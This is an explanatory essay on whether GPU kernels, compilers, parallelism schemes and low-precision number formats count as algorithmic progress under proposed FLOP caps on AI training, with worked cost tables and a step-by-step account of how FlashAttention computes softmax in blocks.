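# Whether GPU kernels, compilers and low-precision training count as algorithmic progress

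## What do kernels, compilers and number formats do in AI training?

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, done on specialized chips. This work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication. A language model learns by predicting text, measuring its error and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it. Its training compute is the total number of FLOP this takes. Developers can reduce the cost of training by finding a learning procedure that needs fewer operations, or by running the same operations faster or more cheaply. The second approach is systems engineering, which includes writing kernels (programs that run one operation on a chip), building compilers (software that turns a model's code into kernels), spreading a model over thousands of chips, and storing numbers in fewer bits.

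Whether kernels, compilers and number formats count as algorithmic progress would become a legal question if governments adopted certain proposals to halt frontier AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and restricting research that would make AI more capable. It includes both measures because capability currently grows through computing power and better algorithms, so limiting only one would still let capability grow through the other. The paper relies on an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The restrictions would clearly cover research into a training method that reaches the same capability with a tenth of the operations. A faster kernel is harder to classify because it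 performs the same number of operations in less time. Someone would have to decide whether the restrictions cover such engineering, and that depends partly on what it does inside the machine.

### One training step, from code to chip

In each training step, the program feeds the model a batch of tokens (words or fragments of words). In the forward pass, each layer in turn transforms the batch, and the model produces a prediction. The program then compares the prediction with the real text, works backward through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error, and changes every weight slightly.

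Almost all the arithmetic in both passes is matrix multiplication, which here means multiplying a table of numbers that represents the tokens by a table of weights. MLC's *What Makes a Kernel Fast* sets out the usual convention, which counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix therefore takes 2 × M × N × K FLOP. For a layer with 8,192 × 8,192 weights and a batch of 4,096 tokens, each represented by 8,192 numbers, the forward multiplication takes about 550 billion FLOP.

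A researcher writes this matrix multiplication as one line of Python, often using PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. The library has to look up what kind of numbers the matrices hold, choose a kernel and launch it on a graphics processing unit (GPU). Horace He calls the time this takes overhead in *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* (2022). On his machine, Python performed 32 million additions a second. In the time one addition took, NVIDIA's A100 GPU could have performed 9.75 million FLOP. Large kernels mostly hide this overhead, because the library can queue the next ones while the GPU is busy. With small kernels, the GPU finishes before the next one is ready and sits idle. A compiler reduces the overhead by tracing the whole sequence of operations in advance, so the program doesn't have to work out what to do each time.

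A kernel loads its inputs from the GPU's main memory into small memories beside the arithmetic units, computes, and writes the outputs back, as *FlashAttention-2* (2023) describes. The NVIDIA H100, which policy proposals often use as a unit of computing capacity, has 132 processors, called streaming multiprocessors, that do this in parallel. A matrix-multiplication kernel cuts the matrices into tiles and divides them among these processors. Doubling the edge length of square tiles roughly halves the number of times the kernel must load the same data from main memory, as long as the tiles still fit in the small memories.

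Each multiprocessor contains Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of a matrix in one instruction. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* gives the example of 4 × 4 blocks. Other arithmetic runs on ordinary units, which are much slower. On the A100, they run at 19.5 trillion FLOP per second, compared with 312 trillion for the Tensor Cores.

### Why chips wait for data

A chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a ceiling that it reaches only when its numbers arrive in time. The H100's memories trade size against speed, as measurements and specifications in *FlashAttention-3* (2024) and *FlashSampling* (2026) show:

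| Memory on the H100 | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory, beside the arithmetic units | 228 KiB per multiprocessor, about 30 MB in all | 31 TB/s |
| L2 cache, on the chip | 50 MB | 12 TB/s |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM), off the chip | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |

The weights and intermediate results of a large model fit only in the slowest of these. The H100 can perform 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers and fetch 3.35 trillion bytes per second from HBM. To keep its Tensor Cores busy, a kernel must therefore perform about 295 FLOP for every byte it moves. Austin, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, call a computation's FLOP per byte its arithmetic intensity. A kernel is compute-bound, or limited by the speed of arithmetic, when its arithmetic intensity is above the chip's ratio, and limited by data movement when it is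 below.

The layer described above is compute-bound. The arithmetic in its multiplication takes 556 microseconds, while moving the data, at least 268 megabytes at 16 bits per number, takes 80. The next operation is usually simple, such as replacing every negative output with zero. That needs one operation per number, which takes about a microsecond even on the ordinary arithmetic units. But if it runs as a separate kernel, it has to read 67 megabytes from HBM and write 67 back, which takes 40 microseconds. Four such operations in a row add 160 microseconds, more than a quarter of the multiplication's time, although they involve well under a thousandth of its arithmetic.

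The remedy is operator fusion, which Horace He calls the most important optimization in deep learning compilers. A fused kernel carries out several operations while the data stays on the chip, instead of writing each intermediate result to HBM and reading it back. Fusing the four small operations cuts their 160 microseconds to about 40, and fusing them into the end of the multiplication saves most of the remaining 40. Compilers find many fusions automatically, but engineers write the harder ones by hand. *FlashAttention* (2022) presented one for attention, the operation that relates each token to the others. A compiler's overall speedup depends on the model. The host who introduced He's talk *Building Machine Learning Systems for a Trillion Trillion Floating Point Operations* credited PyTorch's compiler with a speedup of 2 to 4 times but cited no benchmark.

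Newer chips have mostly made the wait for data worse, because their arithmetic speed has grown faster than their memory bandwidth. Based on figures from NVIDIA and *FlashSampling* for 16-bit arithmetic, the ratio of FLOP to bytes rose from about 139 on the V100 to 153 on the larger-memory A100 and 295 on the H100, then fell to 281 on the B200, whose memory bandwidth grew slightly faster than its arithmetic speed. A layer in NVIDIA's guide that performs 315 FLOP per byte is well above the V100's ratio but only slightly above the H100's, so it is closer to being limited by memory on the H100.

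Data also has to move between chips, since no single GPU can hold a frontier model or train it in a reasonable time. A parallelism scheme determines which parts of the model and the batch each chip holds, and when the chips exchange results. According to NVIDIA, the direct links between H100s carry 900 gigabytes per second, roughly a quarter of the bandwidth of each chip's HBM. Connections across a data center are slower still. Good schemes send less data between chips, or send it while the chips are computing.

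### Fewer bits per number

Numerical precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store and multiply each number. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that holds its significant digits. FP32 uses 32 bits, BF16 uses 16, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. BF16 covers about the same range as FP32 but keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. FP4 can represent at most sixteen values.

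Multiplying numbers with fewer bits takes smaller circuits, so a chip can fit more of these circuits. The H100's Tensor Cores peak at 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8. NVIDIA's product page lists figures twice as high because it assumes structured sparsity, a fixed pattern of zeros that the hardware can skip. Ordinary training does not have this pattern.

Precision also affects data movement. An 8-bit number takes half the bytes of a 16-bit one, so HBM can deliver twice as many per second. Because FP8 also roughly doubles peak arithmetic speed, a matrix multiplication becomes compute-bound at about the same batch size as before. If only the weights are stored in 8 bits and the multiplication is still done in 16, peak speed doesn't change, but the batch needed to keep the chip busy halves, from 240 tokens to 120 in a worked problem for a Google chip in How To Scale Your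 Model. Shorter numbers introduce more rounding error, so training software mixes formats. According to NVIDIA, the H100's "transformer engine" switches between FP8 and 16-bit arithmetic layer by layer and rescales the numbers to fit the format. Whether the model still learns equally well is a separate question from how fast it trains.

### What a training run costs

Four quantities set the price of the chip time in a training run:

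**cost = p × C / (P × u)**

C is the number of operations the run needs, P is the chip's peak FLOP/s in the chosen number format, u is the utilization (the share of that peak the run achieves), and p is the price of one chip for one hour. P is per second and p is per hour, so the denominator needs a factor of 3,600.

Better learning algorithms lower the training compute C. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, defines software progress in training as using less training compute to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or data. For a standard language model, C is roughly 6 FLOP per weight per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward, so a model with 17 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 10^24 FLOP. Kernels, compilers and parallelism schemes raise the hardware utilization u without changing C, while lower precision raises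 the peak throughput P.

How To Scale Your Model reports that even an H100 kept supplied with data usually reaches only 80 to 85% of its claimed peak. Utilization over a whole training run is lower because of communication, small operations and idle gaps, and Scher and colleagues assume 50% when they estimate training costs. Engineers also sometimes discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again in the backward pass. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the operations performed from 6 to 8 per weight per token, which makes the chip look busier without the model learning any more. "Model FLOP utilization" excludes the repeated work, so it is 40% for a run that keeps its chips at 53% of peak while repeating the forward pass. C and u must follow the same convention, and here both count only the operations the model itself requires.

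Suppose, then, that a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP on H100s in BF16, at 40% utilization, and pays $2.65 per chip-hour, an on-demand price that the cloud vendor Spheron has listed. Each chip completes 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600, or about 1.42 × 10^18, useful operations an hour. The run takes 702,000 chip-hours, which is 29 days on a thousand chips, and costs $1.86 million. The other rows of the table change one thing at a time, with illustrative sizes for the gains:

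| Change | C (FLOP) | P (trillion FLOP/s) | u | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 | 989 | 40% | 702,000 | $1.86 million |
| Learning algorithm needs half the operations | 5 × 10^23 | 989 | 40% | 351,000 | $0.93 million |
| Better kernels, compiler or parallelism | 10^24 | 989 | 50% | 562,000 | $1.49 million |
| FP8, same utilization | 10^24 | 1,979 | 40% | 351,000 | $0.93 million |
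| FP8, only the arithmetic speeds up | 10^24 | 1,979 | 25% | 561,000 | $1.49 million |

The better learning algorithm and the first FP8 case save the same amount of money, but only the learning algorithm changes the FLOP count, which is what a FLOP cap would limit.

The last row shows P and u changing together, as they usually do. If arithmetic at full speed fills 40% of the original running time, doubling the peak halves that part and leaves the other 60% unchanged. The run then takes 80% as long, and utilization drops to 25% of the new, higher peak. Most actual FP8 runs should fall between the two cases, because shorter numbers also speed up some of the data movement. Better kernels can recover part of the difference, which is one reason engineers tend to develop new number formats and new kernels together.

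A change that improves C can make u worse. A new model design may need fewer operations but run inefficiently because those operations are small or do not fit the Tensor Cores. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs*, a guide to training on Google's own AI chips, warns developers that a 20% gain on benchmarks is worth nothing if it comes with a 20% loss in hardware efficiency. Whether anyone adopts such a design may depend on whether a kernel engineer can make it run fast.

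## What do researchers mean by algorithmic progress?

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" in two senses. Some mean a reduction in the number of operations needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance, while others mean any reduction in the cost of reaching that level. A faster kernel lowers the cost without changing the number of operations, so it counts as progress only in the second sense. Most published estimates of the rate of progress use the first sense.

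### Counting operations

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, asked how much less computation it took over the years to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. Their fixed level of performance was AlexNet's score on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures. AlexNet placed the right label among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. They trained most of the later models themselves and noted when each one reached that score. They then calculated:

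**training compute = FLOP per image × images per epoch × epochs**

An epoch is one pass through all the training images. AlexNet needed 90 epochs at 0.77 billion FLOP per image, while EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 4 epochs at 0.39 billion. Both used the same images, so the ratio of their training compute is (90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39), or about 44. The required compute therefore fell about 44-fold in seven years, halving roughly every 16 months.

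This formula doesn't depend on the chip or on how long training took. The FLOP per image depend on the model's design, and the number of epochs depends on how quickly the model learns. Doubling the speed of every kernel in 2015 would not have changed the result of 44.

Hernandez and Brown also looked at the dollar cost of training. The number of operations needed to reach a higher score on ImageNet fell by a factor of 10 in about four years. Entrants in DawnBench, a public contest in cheap and fast training, cut the price of reaching that score from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, less than a year after the organizers announced the contest. The drop in price reflects better learning algorithms, faster chips, cheaper cloud services and higher utilization, so OpenAI, where both researchers worked, called dollar cost "less narrowly focused on algorithmic progress" in its summary of the study.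 The gap between 10 and 184 doesn't measure systems engineering, since the two figures cover different periods and hardware prices also changed.

Hernandez and Brown left lower precision, higher GPU utilization and better kernels out of their measurement, but they did not rule them out as algorithmic progress. They list all three among the reasons why 44 could be an underestimate of the gain in efficiency.

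Retraining every important language model would cost far too much, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the rate statistically. They gathered about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. For each they had the number of weights (N), the number of training tokens (D), the publication date and the model's error in predicting a standard set of texts. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates this error (L) to the size of the model and its data:

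**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to data. Their preferred version sets E to zero because their data could not determine it precisely. They then added time to the formula by multiplying N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date. If a 2022 model predicts text better than a 2018 model with the same N and D, they attribute the difference to algorithmic progress. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the growth rates of the two factors add up to a growth rate for compute. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a little under a threefold fall each year, close to the rate that Scher and colleagues assume in their proposed agreement.

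This calculation also leaves out hours, money and the type of chip, so a kernel that trains the same model on the same data in half the time changes none of the inputs. Yet Ho and colleagues name FlashAttention in their introduction as an example of an algorithmic improvement, alongside the transformer, the design nearly all language models now use. Like Hernandez and Brown, they count more as algorithmic progress than they measure.

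In Epoch AI's 2026 guide, Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, prefers the term "software progress", because much of the measured gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. An innovation that halves the training compute needed has a "compute efficiency gain" of 2. Multiplying the gain by the compute actually used gives "effective compute", the amount the older methods would have needed. Ho guesses that the gain is about tenfold a year, counting training after the main run, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times.

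### Counting cost

AI companies pay for chips, so a saving is worth the same to them whatever its source. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes progress in terms of "compute multipliers". In his example, a multiplier of 2 lets a company reach a score of 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. The innovation can be a change to the model's architecture or a more efficient way of running the model on its hardware. He adds that new generations of chips have the same effect. He says DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was unusually cheap to train, fits the usual trend of falling costs, and he describes the innovations behind it as mostly about engineering efficiency.

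Amodei cites a rate of 1.68x a year from a paper his team published in 2020, which matches Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time. He then guesses that the current rate is about 4x a year. He says the older figure is too low because progress has probably sped up and because the figure left out efficiency and hardware. He doesn't say how much each contributes to the difference, so we can't tell from the two rates how far progress accelerated. He has access to private data, but no published measurement supports the 4x figure.

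Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, also takes a broad view. He cataloged 36 innovations used in the main training stage of DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, to estimate how much compute researchers had used to develop them. He explicitly included improvements in hardware utilization. By his categories, 16 of the 36 are systems work:

- Seven make each training step cheaper. They include FlashAttention and three methods for 8-bit arithmetic.
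- Nine help developers train across many chips. They include ZeRO, which divides up data that each chip would otherwise store in full.

Barnett marks 13 of these 16 innovations, all but the three 8-bit methods, as mathematically equivalent to the operations they replaced. He counted innovations without measuring how much each one helped, so 16 out of 36 doesn't measure their share of progress. He also cites Ho and colleagues' threefold rate as the current pace of algorithmic progress, although that rate can't directly include speedups from those 16 innovations. A policy that used both his list and that rate would be combining two different senses of "algorithmic progress".

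### One kernel, two scores

The training run from the previous section used 10^24 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilization, which took 702,000 chip-hours and cost $1.86 million. If engineers rewrite the kernels and raise utilization to 60%, the run takes 468,000 chip-hours and costs $1.24 million. It still uses 10^24 FLOP, because the same model trains on the same data. The improvement is therefore 1.5x when measured by cost (1.86 / 1.24), but 1x, or no progress, when measured by operation count.

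The cost measure would also give 1.5x if the kernels stayed the same and the cloud provider cut its price from $2.65 to $1.77 an hour. Separating the kernel's effect from the discount requires holding the chips and their price fixed. Other areas of computing already do something similar. Hernandez and Brown describe a benchmark of 1,892 mixed-integer problems, which are optimization problems where some quantities must be whole numbers. Its designer timed successive releases of commercial software on the same hardware and found that speed doubled every 13 months. A program could get faster through better mathematics or more efficient code.

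The table compares the three ways of measuring, if everything else stays the same:

| Change | Operation count | Cost on the same chips at the same price | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm needs half the operations | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| Better kernels raise utilization from 40% to 60% | 1x | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| New chip performs twice as many operations per dollar | 1x | 1x | 2x |
| Cloud provider cuts its price by a third | 1x | 1x | 1.5x |

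### Does counting systems gains count compute twice?

Forecasters often estimate growth in effective compute by multiplying the growth in training compute by the rate of algorithmic progress. This method works only if no gain is counted in both numbers. Hernandez and Brown applied it to the period from 2012 to 2018. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and algorithms became 25 times as efficient, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold.

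Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that Amodei's multipliers fail this test. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), he sorts improvements in large language models (LLMs) into five categories:

- Improvements to the core learning algorithm, such as the transformer and better optimizers.
- Methods that make long context windows practical. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once.
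- "Optimizations" for a particular hardware and training setup, including parallelism, FlashAttention, other low-level GPU code and the use of fewer bits per number.
- Better training data, including data that other models generate.
- Changes that are hard to express as efficiency, such as training on human feedback or adding images.

Byrnes thinks optimizations have a ceiling, because utilization can't exceed 100% and a number can't have less than one bit. A run at 40% utilization can gain at most 2.5x from better utilization. Amodei's figure of 4x a year would compound to about 16,000x in seven years, but Byrnes estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer, come to less than 10x. He therefore suspects that Amodei's figure includes gains that others would count as growth in compute or better hardware.

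This may misread Amodei. As one commenter objected, Amodei gave 4x as the rate in 2025 and never claimed that it had held for seven years. Byrnes thinks the earlier rate can't have been much lower, but he says he has no experience training LLMs. His accounting argument doesn't depend on that dispute, and he makes it with two examples.

In the first case, a company trains at 60% utilization and then buys more chips. Connecting more chips is harder, so utilization falls to 40% until better GPU programming brings it back to 60%. The company might call that improvement a 1.5x multiplier. Byrnes would record the overall change as more compute, because utilization only returned to its original level.

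A numerical example shows that he is right about the total. Suppose the company goes from 10,000 chips to 20,000. At 60% utilization, the original chips do the work of 6,000 chips running at full speed. After the purchase, 20,000 chips at 40% do the work of 8,000, and the new kernels raise this to 12,000, so compute has doubled. Multiplying this doubling by 1.5 for the kernels would wrongly give a threefold gain, because the doubling already includes the kernel gain. Hernandez and Brown remark that kernels could raise their 25x estimate. If they had included kernels in it and then multiplied by growth in the operations that training runs performed, they would have counted the kernels twice.

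The objection fails when the chips stay the same. Suppose a company with 10,000 chips raises utilization from 40% to 60%. An analyst who measures compute by counting chips, or by adding up their peak speeds, records no growth and has to add the 1.5x gain separately. An analyst who counts the operations performed has already included the gain and should add nothing. Amodei's use of his multiplier also avoids double counting. He compares the cost of reaching a given level of performance in different years, to judge whether DeepSeek-V3 was surprisingly cheap, and doesn't multiply the result by growth in FLOP.

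Byrnes's second example concerns low-bit formats. A company buys chips that can multiply shorter numbers quickly, its staff adapt the training software, and the price of training falls by a factor of 1.3. Byrnes would credit the hardware, because an outsider would see a company switching to chips with more peak FLOP per dollar. But the saving needed both the new circuits and the new software, so no calculation can divide it between them. The software is clearly a separate cause when it improves after the chips are already in use. For example, the H100 already supported FP8 when it went on sale, so a company that first trained in BF16 on its H100s and later learned to train in FP8 could gain up to a factor of 2 without buying anything. One commenter on Byrnes's post doubts that the two are often this easy to separate, since engineers have to re-optimize their software for every new chip.

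Even where Byrnes is right about the bookkeeping, without the new kernels the company in the first example would have had the work of 8,000 chips instead of 12,000, a third less. Byrnes accepts this, and says that a flat utilization figure can hide a lot of innovation because engineers have to keep innovating to stop it from falling. Utilization figures that another commenter collected for large training runs from 2019 to 2025 all lie between 30% and 55%. A forecaster can record the whole doubling as compute and get the right total, but a regulator considering whether to restrict kernel research needs to know how much work would be lost without the new kernels.

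Growth in compute causes a similar problem for the operation count. According to Epoch AI's guide, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design was 6.3x in experiments at 10^15 FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The measured efficiency gain over older designs therefore grows as developers scale up their transformers, even if nobody invents anything, and an estimate based purely on FLOP can count that growth as algorithmic progress.

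Byrnes illustrates his categories with nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests the difference could break down into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from optimizations and 8x from better data. He offers this split as a plausibility check and hasn't tested it, but it shows how much the measures can differ for one model. Progress would be 40x by operation count, 100x by cost on fixed hardware and 600x by total cost.

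### Performance at what?

All of these measures hold performance fixed, so each requires a choice of performance test. The 8x that Byrnes attributes to data depends on that choice. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat was trained on a curated collection of educational text. The educational text should help a lot on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Byrnes thinks better data helps much less when the test is predicting a fixed set of texts, as it was for Ho and colleagues.

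In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, Anson Ho (2024) points out that the estimated rate of progress can change with both the test and the required score. When Ho and colleagues directly compared models that performed about equally well, they found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, while the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, another 2019 model, halved every 14.9 months.

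Ho uses context length to show that whether progress looks steady or sudden depends on the test. Error in predicting text fell fairly steadily over the years, but context windows grew slowly until around 2022, when the FlashAttention kernel appeared, and then grew dramatically.

Kernels can also affect the operation count indirectly, through context length. Models predict text better when given more of the preceding text, and Ho and colleagues did not control for context length. If a kernel makes longer contexts practical and developers use them, later models will have lower error for the same N and D, and the fit will attribute the difference to algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly reduction in error from longer contexts was 10 to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress.

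It is unclear how much of that is due to FlashAttention. Ho's evidence is that the timing coincides, and other methods also made long contexts practical. Byrnes gives much of the credit to multi-query attention, a 2019 architecture change that reduced the memory long contexts need, and to its successors. He lists FlashAttention with the optimizations, but if Ho is right, it also belongs in another of Byrnes's categories, with the methods that made long contexts possible.

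In a controlled experiment, FlashAttention would still score 1x, meaning no improvement. Training the same model on the same data at the same context length would take practically the same number of FLOPs and reach practically the same performance with or without the kernel. Its effect appears only in data on models that were actually trained, because developers used the memory and time it saved to train models they would not otherwise have attempted.

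## Do faster kernels and compilers change what a model computes?

An exact optimization is a software change that leaves the function a model computes the same, apart from rounding. FlashAttention's gain by operation count is 1x only if it is exact, so that a model trained with it learns the same thing from the same data. Its exactness follows from algebra that we can check with a small example.

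### How standard attention fills slow memory

In attention, each token gathers information from other tokens. The model computes three lists of numbers for every token, called its query, key and value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second is to the first. The softmax function turns a token's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the token's output is the average of the values under those weights. Leaving out a constant that scales the scores, the calculation is:

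**S = QKᵀ, P = softmax(S), O = PV**

If there are N tokens and each list has d numbers, then Q, K, V and O each have N × d entries, while S and P each have N × N.

A standard implementation runs the three steps as separate kernels, writing S to HBM and reading it back, then doing the same with P. *FlashAttention* tested a medium-sized GPT-2 with 1,024 tokens per sequence, 64 sequences per batch and 16 attention heads (parallel copies of the calculation in each layer). At that size, S and P each have about 1.07 billion entries per layer, or 2.1 GB at 16 bits per number, while the output takes 0.13 GB. Doubling the sequence length would double the output and quadruple S and P.

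Ordinary operator fusion can't remove this traffic because softmax divides by a total over the whole row of scores. A kernel that has processed only part of a row can't yet produce any final weights. *Sim-FA* (2026) gives this as the reason programs used to write all of S to main memory.

### A softmax computed in blocks

FlashAttention computes provisional results and corrects them as it goes. Like a matrix-multiplication kernel, it divides its inputs (Q, K and V) into tiles that fit in the memory beside the arithmetic units. For each row, it keeps the largest score so far, a running total for the softmax and a running weighted sum of the values.

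Suppose one token has the scores 3, 4, 5 and 3, and the corresponding values are the single numbers 8, 4, 10 and 16. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, but this example uses powers of 2, which work the same way and are easier to check by hand. Programs first subtract the largest score, 5, to keep the powers from growing too large to store. This doesn't affect the weights, because it divides every power by the same amount. The powers are then 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 0.25, which add up to 2. Dividing each power by 2 gives weights of 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 12.5%. Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives an output of 1 + 1 + 5 + 2 = 9.

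FlashAttention gets the same answer without ever holding all four scores. Here the first block contains the scores 3 and 4, and the second contains 5 and 3:

| Step | Largest score | Total of powers | Weighted sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process block 1 | 4 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 8 + 1 × 4 = 8 |
| Find a larger score and halve the earlier results | 5 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Add block 2 | 5 | 0.75 + 1 + 0.25 = 2 | 4 + 1 × 10 + 0.25 × 16 = 18 |

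The output is 18 / 2, which is again 9. The first block used 4 as the largest score instead of 5, so its powers were all too large by a factor of 2. In the real calculation, the kernel multiplies its earlier results by e^(old maximum − new maximum). The answer is the same however the scores are divided into blocks.

The backward pass needs P again. FlashAttention doesn't store it. It saves a little information about each row's maximum and total, and recomputes the scores from Q and K on the chip. This adds operations, as the measurements for the GPT-2 test on an A100 show:

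| Forward and backward attention | Standard | FlashAttention | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (billion FLOP) | 66.6 | 75.2 | 13% more |
| Data moved to and from HBM (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 | 89% less |
| Runtime (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 times as fast |

FlashAttention does more arithmetic than standard attention but finishes much sooner, because standard attention spends most of its time waiting for data. A measure that counted every operation would therefore rate FlashAttention as slightly worse. The FlashAttention paper also proves that no exact method can asymptotically improve on its memory traffic across all sizes of on-chip memory. The changes in later versions mostly keep the arithmetic units busier.

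### From FlashAttention to FlashAttention-4

FlashAttention-2 used more of the GPU's processors by dividing the work along the sequence. In FlashAttention-3, which was redesigned for the H100, the Tensor Cores multiply one block while other units compute the softmax for another. According to NVIDIA's *Next Generation of FlashAttention*, FlashAttention-3 reached 740 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 75% of the chip's peak, and ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as FlashAttention-2.

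The newest numbered version, *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026), is for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, such as the B200. The paper starts from the fact that the B200's Tensor Cores are about twice as fast as the H100's, but the unit that computes exponentials is no faster. In each clock cycle, one multiprocessor can perform 8,192 FLOP of matrix multiplication but only 16 exponentials. For a typical block of 256 queries and 128 keys, the exponentials in the softmax, once a minor step, take 2,048 cycles, as long as the matrix multiplications.

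In FlashAttention-4, Zadouri and colleagues reduce the load on the exponential unit by computing 10 to 25% of the exponentials on the ordinary arithmetic units, using a polynomial approximation. They also skip the running softmax's correction step unless the largest score has risen enough to require a correction factor above 256. Skipping it is safe because the kernel keeps using the old maximum and divides by the matching total at the end. FlashAttention-4 reaches 1,613 trillion FLOP/s on the B200, 71% of the GPU's peak.

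*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, September 2026) reported a kernel that reached 1,786.8 trillion FLOP/s on a B200, compared with 1,582.5 trillion for FlashAttention-4 in the same test. The test used attention in which every token can attend to every other. Language models that generate text use a causal mask, which prevents tokens from attending to later ones. With the mask, the new kernel was 8% faster than FlashAttention-4 in the backward pass but 1.5% slower in the forward pass.

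Much of this work lets software reach speeds that a new chip makes possible but older code can't achieve. At 32,768 tokens on the B200, NVIDIA found that FlashAttention-4 ran 3.6 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 in the forward pass and 3.15 times as fast in the backward pass. Together AI's *To Infinity and Beyond* reports that matrix-multiplication kernels written for Blackwell, the B200's generation, still worked on NVIDIA's next-generation Vera Rubin system but reached only 42 to 44% of the attainable speed.

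### What compilers do

PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, traces a model's operations and looks for groups it can fuse. For GPUs, it then generates kernels in Triton, a language for describing operations on blocks of numbers. The Triton compiler assigns those operations to the chip's threads. XLA does similar work for Google's chips.

Besides fusing operations, a compiler chooses their order and overlaps them where possible. Kernel engineers face the same scheduling problem within attention. Under a causal mask, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so blocks near the end of the sequence take longest. FlashAttention-4 starts with the longest blocks so that one processor isn't still working after the others have finished.

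Compilers also use autotuning. They generate several versions of a kernel, for example with different block sizes, then time each one on the actual chip and keep the fastest. Engineers also do this for handwritten kernels, and *Sim-FA* notes that the block sizes in FlashAttention-3 came from such measurements. The best choice is hard to calculate in advance because large blocks take up space in the small on-chip memories that other optimizations also need.

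In *PyTorch 2*, Ansel and colleagues (2024) found that torch.compile made training 1.41 times as fast on average, across more than 180 models on an A100. Handwritten kernels are still much faster for attention. FlashAttention-4's forward pass was 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a version written in Triton. But Stashuk and colleagues wrote a faster kernel in an extension of Triton that gives engineers direct control over scheduling and on-chip memory, which suggests that Triton's lack of such control explains much of the gap.

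A compiler that only merges neighboring operations would not derive the running softmax, because that requires rewriting the formula, but it can reuse the method once someone has supplied it. In PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4*, a researcher describes a change to the attention scores in a few lines of Python, and torch.compile builds it into a kernel based on FlashAttention-4.

### The same function with different rounding

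Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect the result. BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258. Kernels usually keep running sums in FP32, which makes the effect much smaller but doesn't remove it.

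Tiling changes the order in which numbers are added, and the running softmax introduces extra multiplications that are also rounded. Fusion can skip a rounding step, because an intermediate result that stays on the chip does not have to be converted to 16 bits. Even autotuning can change the last digits of the result by choosing a different block size.

Some kernels can give different results when run twice on the same input. In the backward pass of *FlashAttention-4*, many processors add their contributions to the same gradients (the numbers that determine how each weight should change) in whatever order they finish. The default kernel would therefore fail a test that required bit-for-bit identical results, even if it were compared only with itself. An optional mode keeps the order constant but runs at 85 to 90% of the normal speed.

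These differences are small at each step, but training repeats the calculation many thousands of times. In *Is Flash Attention Stable?*, Golden, Hsia and colleagues (2024) compared BF16 versions of FlashAttention and standard attention with a 64-bit reference. FlashAttention's largest error was about ten times that of standard attention. The gap between the two methods grew with longer sequences and shrank with larger blocks, as expected if the correction steps caused it.

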